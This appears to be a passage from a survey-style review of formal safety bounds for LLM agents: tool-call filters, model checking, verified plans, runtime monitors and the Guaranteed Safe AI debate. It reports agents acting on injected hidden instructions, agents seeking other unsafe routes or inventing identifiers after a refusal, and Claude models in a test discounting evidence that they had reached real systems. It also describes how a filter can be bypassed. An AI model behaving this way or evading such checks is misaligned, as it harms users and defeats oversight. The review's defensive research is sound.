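Because of this gap in the logs, a filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact gave the unseen hazards zero probability. It forbade nothing and certified zero risk, but an adversarial policy still caused harm in every trial. Forbidding every action with fewer than ten observations was safe but ruled out 80.2% of the combinations of state and action. The new filter forbade only about four of the 96 combinations. It blocked untried calls that could lead to harm, and a competent agent still completed 99% of its tasks.

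Baheri and Wei then tested language models with the same filter, without rebuilding it. They ran three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, each at two settings for randomness, plus the scripted agent. Each of these seven policies ran for 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the agent encountered hidden instructions meant to make it cause harm. When the filter refused a call, the model could try again, and the episode ended safely after four refusals in a row. The table shows the scripted agent and the models at the setting without randomness.

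| Policy | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Up to 84.7% of a policy's episodes ended in harm without the filter, while none of the 1,050 episodes with it did. The largest model caused harm only when attacked, in 31 of the 39 cases, and the filter prevented all 31 without reducing the model's success rate. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded far more often with the filter, because when the filter refused an action, the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

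These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. This hardly affects the guarantee, which covers any policy, but it does affect how realistic the task is. The models replied with the name of one of six tools. An agent that writes its own shell commands can write each call in countless ways, and an engineer would have to sort these into a finite set of categories without putting a harmful call in a harmless category.

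### What the filter has to know

**The list of possible outcomes must be complete.** The guarantee fails if the list omits an outcome that can occur, whereas including impossible outcomes only loosens the bound. In the file-system test, the certified risk rounded to 0.00. As the example with 4,000 calls shows, no realistic amount of logging could certify a risk that low for a call that might cause harm directly. The filter had presumably blocked nearly every listed route to harm, so its safety depended mainly on the engineer's lists and much less on the estimated probabilities.

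**The predicates must capture everything relevant in the history.** Once the abstract state and the call are known, earlier events must not change the probabilities of the next state. Suppose an agent may transfer at most 1,000 euros a day and the only predicate is "this transfer is below 1,000 euros". Ten transfers of 900 euros in one day would each satisfy the predicate but together exceed the limit, so the state also has to record how much the agent has already sent that day.

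Baheri and Wei show that if this condition is violated, but the history can change the probabilities of the next state by a total of at most η, the certified risk rises by at most Tη/2 over T calls. For ten calls and η = 0.08, this could add 0.40, eight times the budget of 0.05 in the file-system test. Keeping the possible increase within 0.05 would require η ≤ 0.01.

They also tested for such dependence by checking whether the previous state helps to predict the next one, and found none in the 15 combinations of state and action with enough data. When they deleted the predicate for confirmation, the test detected dependence in four of seven combinations, so it can reveal that a set of predicates is inadequate. It cannot show that a set is adequate, because it examines only one step of history and only the situations in the logs.

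**The filter's guarantee holds only if every harmful effect passes through the filter.** Suppose the agent is allowed to write to a folder, and another program runs the scripts in that folder every night. A script written there could delete data without any "delete" call. Writes to that folder would need their own category, with deletion among the possible outcomes. The guarantee also fails if the agent can change the filter or reach a tool without going through it.

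**The filter must evaluate the predicates correctly.** A program can read a file path or add up payments, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes interpretation. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a filter can guarantee a rule when the predicates are exact, but when it relies on a fallible judge, typically another language model, it can only trade missed violations against false alarms.

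Ray also points out that refusals change what the agent proposes next, so error rates measured without a filter may not apply once the filter is running. Suppose a judge misses 5% of violations and the agent makes four independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. An attacker who can influence the wording may succeed much more often. A worst-case analysis can include the judge's errors as possible outcomes of a call, but it needs a limit on those errors that holds for every wording.

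### Exact answers for one model

If an operator plans to run one particular model, a bound on all models may be needlessly strict. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, check a single model without analysing its network. They need a task with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. From the starting state, their tool

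1. describes the state in a prompt,
2. asks the model for an action,
3. adds the states to which that action can lead, and
4. repeats this for each new state until none are left.

The result is a Markov chain containing exactly the states that this model can reach. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes the probability of harm. The network's size affects only how long each answer takes, because the tool runs the network on individual prompts and doesn't have to bound its outputs over a region of inputs.

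Gross and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in it. Four of the models had a 0.96 to 0.98 probability of falling into a hole, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it could reach only four cells. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so Mistral never reached it.

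The models answered slowly. One that reasons at length before answering took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake and timed out after five hours on a simple stock-trading task. Building and checking the chain for the trained policies took at most five seconds, so Storm isn't the bottleneck.

The larger restriction is that the model sees only the current state. If it saw the full transcript, each history would need its own prompt. If every call can have two results, a task of 30 calls has up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, complete transcripts, even when the model's answers are fixed. Gross and colleagues fix the answers by setting the random seed, so the exact probability applies to one model, prompt template and seed, and changing any of these requires a new check.

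*Pro²Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the risk for one agent from its own recorded runs. The tool turns the runs into a Markov chain over predicates and intervenes when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In a household-robot example, the probability that a fork ends up in a running microwave rises from 0.04 at the start to 0.34 once the fork is inside. This estimate is a useful early warning, but it describes only how the recorded agent tends to behave. In the file-system test, a certificate based only on the logging agent's behaviour put the risk at zero, but it permitted an adversarial policy that caused harm every time.

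### Checking workflows, contracts and plans

Some agents follow a **workflow**, a fixed graph in which each node is a model call, a tool call or a request for human approval. The graph is already a finite abstraction, so an analyst can search it before deployment without knowing what the model will write.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four common agent frameworks. To check whether a person must approve every use of a sensitive tool, it removes all approval nodes and searches for a path from the start to the tool. Any path it finds bypasses approval. For rules about the order of calls, it searches combinations of workflow node and automaton state, as model checkers do.

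The search took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues built themselves, 27% had a structural defect such as a dead end, and 55% violated a rule requiring human approval. These percentages don't measure how common such errors are in practice. The search also doesn't check the content of each call, so it can prove that a person is shown every payment before it goes out, but not that the amount is right or that the person reads it.

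A check of content needs **contracts**, which state what must be true before a step and what will be true after it. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses the proof assistant Lean to check that earlier steps establish what each later step requires. For steps that a language model carries out, the system assumes that the model can deliver the promised result. The proof therefore shows that the steps are compatible, but not whether the model delivers that result. A filter doesn't need this assumption because it covers anything a model could do with the permitted calls.

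Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, look at how individually harmless tool calls can combine to cause harm. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. When a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. Together, these legitimate calls disclose private information.

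To prevent this, they label data as private or public and forbid private data from reaching an email unless the user agrees. They modelled the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all sequences of events up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rule and found none with it. The rule still allowed useful sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying the participants. Doshi and colleagues argue that narrow agents like this one are easier to secure than general-purpose agents, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

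A filter that only permits or refuses the next call can't enforce every requirement. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. Once the payment is sent, the filter can't retract it or make the agent send the confirmation. Refusing the payment would also stop agents that would have complied. Ray proves that, with exact predicates, a filter that never interferes with compliant behaviour can enforce only rules whose violation it can detect at the offending call.

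An agent that plans ahead can do more, because a tool can check the whole plan before the first call. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its plan in a small programming language with explicit branches. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks that every call satisfies its tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. In the paper's example, an airline agent plans to cancel a booking less than 24 hours old without checking whether any of its flights has already been flown. The rules also require that check, so the verifier rejects the plan and the model has to repair it.

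The model may not follow a correct plan, so He and colleagues add a monitor that checks each tool call before it executes. Without the monitor, agents with verified plans broke the rules 12 times with one model and 22 times with another in 50 airline tasks. With it, they broke none in 207 tasks across three benchmarks and four models. That result is partly true by construction, since the monitor enforces the same rules used to count violations. It also depends on the contracts describing the tools correctly. If a tool's result contradicts its contract, the monitor stops the run, but only after the call has taken effect.

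### The cost in completed tasks

A filter that blocks too many actions makes an agent useless. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls the conflict between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks the most consequential empirical finding in this literature. It reports that enforcement caught up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation.

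The figures come from one experiment. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A second copy of the same model checked each proposed action against the company's rules. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the share completed without a violation in brackets.

| Model and domain | No judge | Judge with the rules |
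|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the judge, and adding the judge didn't lower it in any of the four settings, so the experiment doesn't show that blocking caused the low figures. Dantas and colleagues attribute them to agents that look for other unsafe routes after a refusal, typically by inventing customer identifiers. But agents without a judge also invented identifiers. Most of the tasks that agents completed under the judge still involved a violation, so the judge evidently let many violations through. A program that accepts only identifiers returned by an earlier call would catch invented ones more reliably, as Sah and colleagues suggest.

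The judge and a planning step together increased computation, raising the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

How many tasks an agent completes seems to depend on what happens after a refusal. When Pro²Guard stopped the robot at a low risk threshold, it prevented 93.6% of unsafe outcomes, but the robot finished only 17.5% of tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found that when Pro²Guard instead prompted the agent to reconsider, the agent completed 80.4% of tasks, but only 65.4% of unsafe outcomes were prevented. The 3-billion-parameter model in the file-system test also did better because it could try again.

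A verified plan gives the agent a way forward after a refusal, and He and colleagues found that it raised success. With Claude Opus 4.6, their system completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of shop tasks, compared with 46.5%. On a harder benchmark of long office and file tasks, it reached only 18.6%, compared with 11.6% for the best alternative. The airline tasks cost about 2.5 times as much as with no safeguards because the agent made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. So a filter doesn't have to reduce the number of safely completed tasks, at least where the rules are clear and formally specified.

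### Turning requirements into formal rules

All these methods prove something about formal rules, while people state their requirements in ordinary language. Suppose a company forbids sending personal data to anyone outside an approved list, and the formal rule checks the main recipient but not copied recipients. A verifier could prove that the agent obeys the rule, and the data could still leak.

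Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck. They cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, turned descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%.

These numbers are weak evidence about current agents. Dantas and colleagues grade them "Very Low", the lowest grade they use, meaning the true values are likely to differ substantially. Seven of the survey's nine main claims get this grade, including the one about the drawbacks of blocking. The translation figures come from a single benchmark of planning problems, not safety rules. Newer models may also do much better.

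People can check the translation. For *SOTERIA*, a language model drafted the contracts and rules, and He and colleagues went through each company policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas for each. They still found wrong and missing rules later, while auditing their experimental results.

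## What would a bound require where the environment cannot be fully modelled?

An engineer can list every possible outcome of a tool call in a file system with six tools, as the filter in the previous section requires. But when an agent advises a patient or negotiates with a supplier, the outcome depends on how a body, a person or a company responds, and nobody has a complete list of the possible responses or reliable equations for predicting them.

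### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a bound would need in such cases. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Alessandro Abate and Clark Barrett, whose work on certificates and closed-loop tools appears in earlier sections. They argue that developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components:

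1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. It is an environment model under another name. It must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects.
2. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It can declare certain states unsafe or limit the probability of harm.
3. A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

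The cruise-control problem already fits this scheme. The proposal is much broader, and its examples include translating computer code, household robots and medical diagnosis.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
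| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 4: automated attacks on the system | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" classes a guarantee as strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or above on its scale. A cruise-control proof reaches verifier level 9, but for a specification at level 3 on a separate scale. The highest level for world models, level 5, uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. That suits rules about the agent's output, such as "send at most ten messages a day", but a rule about consequences needs a model of what the messages cause.

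The world model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification. It can also be correct without giving exact values. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50.

Dalrymple and colleagues treat human behaviour the same way. The model allows a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. The car proof in KeYmaera X does this for the driver ahead.

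### Bodies and societies without equations

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to prove anything. For example, engineers formally checked the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but only for programming errors. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so the check did not cover the other 80%.

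Dickson also says the proposal promises a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme based on the proposal, replied that the specification may permit a stated probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description but doesn't answer the objection, because a bound on a probability also needs a trustworthy model.

The dispute is clearest for machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The co-author replies that the proof doesn't need such precision. It would be enough to check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. Because this test is an over-approximation,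 it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The reply makes the problem far smaller but still requires a sound model of how those proteins interact. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, notes that about 40% of the RNA in humans is still unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, and they suggest the narrower goal of building a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

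| The machine must never make | The model must describe | The proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| anything harmful to people | human bodies over many years | nothing, but nobody can build the model |
| a virus that can enter human cells | viral proteins and cell surfaces | harm by any other route |
| anything on a fixed list | the list and the machine | every danger not on the list |

Each row is easier to prove than the one above it and guarantees less.

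Steve Omohundro, commenting on Dickson's post, points out that engineers build safe bridges without simulating every atom. They follow design rules, and a proof assistant could check that an AI's design obeys them. But such a proof is only as good as the rules, which engineers developed over a long time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the rate is now below 0.4% per decade.

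General-purpose AI has no comparable rules yet. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss the state of the field. The resulting report, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), states that the current science of building trustworthy AI does not fully cover all risks. It lists quantitative risk assessment as an important open area and notes that research benchmarks fail to capture real-world complexity. Testing therefore can't simply make up for missing models of the environment.

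### How loose can a true model be?

A model of the environment can always be made true by allowing more behaviour, but a model that allows any behaviour can't rule out any outcome. Suppose people may bump into the cart from the earlier examples and move it by up to p at each step. The radius then follows r' = 0.5r + p and settles at 2p. If harm begins at a distance of 1 and the cart starts closer than that, the proof works for any p below 0.5. If someone might pick the cart up and carry it away, p has no limit and the reachable set is the whole building.

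A bound exists only if a model of the environment can be loose enough to include everything that might really happen and still tight enough to prove the bound. This is possible in traffic, because tyres and brakes limit what other drivers can do. It is probably not possible for free text, because a model that allows every possible reaction to a message also allows harm after almost any message.

A commenter on the co-author's reply asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. The co-author had already conceded much of this point in the reply, which described natural language as too open a domain for formal safety rules and excluded chatbots. The co-author also considered the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out over a large group.

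Its alternative is to limit what the AI can say. Suppose the AI has to supply a proof that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A free text of 500 characters could be any of more than 10⁷⁰⁰ messages, which leaves room for persuasion or hidden instructions. But most practical questions have many acceptable answers. A designer can make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest plan and fixing a rule for ties, but then someone has to prove that no cheaper plan exists.

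Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI is dangerous, good models of the world must be possible, because an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans must be able to predict the world. This doesn't follow, because a plan needs only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route. A con artist can reliably deceive people without being able to list everything that would deceive them. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

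A further reply is that a guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A per-step error probability of ε = 0.001 gives only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Raising that chance to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. By the 3/N rule, showing that ε is this small would take about 300,000 independent steps without an error, all under deployment conditions. Those conditions won't stay fixed if the agent changes its surroundings or meets people who adapt to it.

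### Defining harm

Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable substitute for harm is subject to Goodhart's law, meaning that it may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

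Their main answer is to specify the states of one system in one setting instead of defining harm in general. "The car hits nothing" is easy to state for the vehicle as a whole, whereas nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian correctly.

That works only if the harm would occur inside the model. Another commenter on Dickson's post describes a program that exchanges ordinary messages with other computers and must never trigger an unknown fault in any of them. The model would have to include every system the program might contact. Forbidding all contact is easy to specify but makes the program useless for most tasks. The commenter adds that software at least behaves exactly, and that biology would be much harder.

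Omohundro would protect the other systems instead. An engineer who proves that a server resists every message in a specified class doesn't need to know which programs will contact it. Like the tool filter, the proof covers any agent, however clever. But it doesn't protect unverified servers or prevent harms such as bad advice.

Even a precise specification may be the wrong one, and a proof that the system meets it would not reveal the error. Song and colleagues distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs.

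### Programs that nobody can analyse

As with reachability in hybrid systems, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do something forbidden. Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because designers can build systems with verification in mind. The infrastructure could also reject any request that an AI submits without a proof.

Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. A program that repeats a safe step exactly 1,000 times has an easy proof that it stops. A program that searches for a counterexample to an open conjecture may have no such proof, so the checker rejects it even if it would do no harm. Undecidability forces the checker to reject some safe programs, but not to accept unsafe ones.

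The computation needed to verify a bound is a separate obstacle. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. But verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and tools can still do it in many useful cases.

One way to make a learned system verifiable is to replace it with explicit code. In a toy example from Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated method converted a network that had learned addition into Python. The verifier Dafny then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, not just those used in training. Addition has an exact definition, which tasks such as recognising a pedestrian lack. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks learning does best, so some unverified networks would remain.

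### A proof about the wrong environment

Hatfield-Dodds's central objection is that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

An event in 2026 partly supports both positions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they reached real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

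Suppose an analyst had proved beforehand that nothing the models did in the simulation could affect an outside machine. The proof would have been correct for the simulation it described, but the models were running in a different environment. Tighter bounds or a better verifier would have made no difference. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone set up the isolation wrongly, the total risk may be about one in a thousand, even if the proof limits the risk inside the simulation to one in a million.

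Writing the premise down helps because, if the model treats the network connection as unknown, the reachable set includes the internet and the verdict is "unknown" until someone establishes that the connection is closed. Checking the premise still takes a measurement, preferably at the network boundary rather than inside the simulation, since a good simulation of the internet is supposed to look real.

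The same gap affects hardware. Dickson asks how the buyer of a verified machine could know that it matches the design in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. He concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections. The co-author's reply proposes cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that users must also be able to trust the hardware.

Proponents also want a **runtime monitor**, a program that compares what happens with what the model predicts and hands control to a simpler backup when they disagree. In a comment on that reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. Monitoring is still useful if the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, because the monitor tests that condition. But the monitor can detect only observable departures from the model,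 and the backup still has to work in the conditions the model got wrong.

### Narrowing the problem until a bound exists

If nobody can model the whole environment, designers can reduce how much of it needs modelling by limiting the agent's tool permissions or shortening the period the bound must cover. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds.

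A backup controller allows even shorter horizons. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an arrangement in which an advanced controller runs freely as long as a simpler one could still recover the situation. The car from the backward analysis drives at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the next second, the worst controller could drive it 21.5 m and bring it to 23 m/s, and braking to a stop would then take another 52.9 m. So if the obstacle is more than 74.4 m away, any controller may drive for one more second, and otherwise the backup brakes.

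Repeating this check every second keeps the car safe indefinitely. By comparison, letting an unknown controller drive for ten seconds without a check required 350 m. However, the backup may take over up to about 34 m before the car needs to brake.

The method depends on having a safe fallback. A car can stop, but an agent can't unsend a message, and shutting down a hospital or power grid may cause harm. If an agent's actions are irreversible, their consequences have to be checked before it acts, which again requires a model of those consequences.

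Designers can also restrict the agent to a well-understood domain. In a reply, the co-author recommends electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of work. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify, but nobody in the exchange gave an estimate. Separate proofs also don't automatically cover the combined system, as the calendar agent's leak showed.

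A narrow tool can also become a general agent without any change to its network. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically, and repeat. The restriction to narrow use holds only if something outside the model enforces it.

### What ARIA has made of the proposal

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple first directed. The present director writes in the programme's revised plan (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

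The programme has since changed course twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that in November 2025 it cancelled a planned investment in specialised AI systems, because Dalrymple expected fast-improving general models to gain the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Later the agency dropped a second funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

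Eight new projects, which share £22 million, are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to contain AI agents. There is good precedent in an American military research programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the human labour these proofs required, which AI can reduce.

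The change supports the critics on scope, since ARIA has moved towards environments made of software, where exact models exist. It also supports the proponents' expectation that AI would make proofs much easier to produce. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proving but doubted that it would soon help with modelling and specification. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, and wants people to audit both carefully.

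The programme runs until the end of 2027. One of its teams working on physical applications interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. ARIA does not report a proven bound on an agent deployed in this work, so the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for is still missing.
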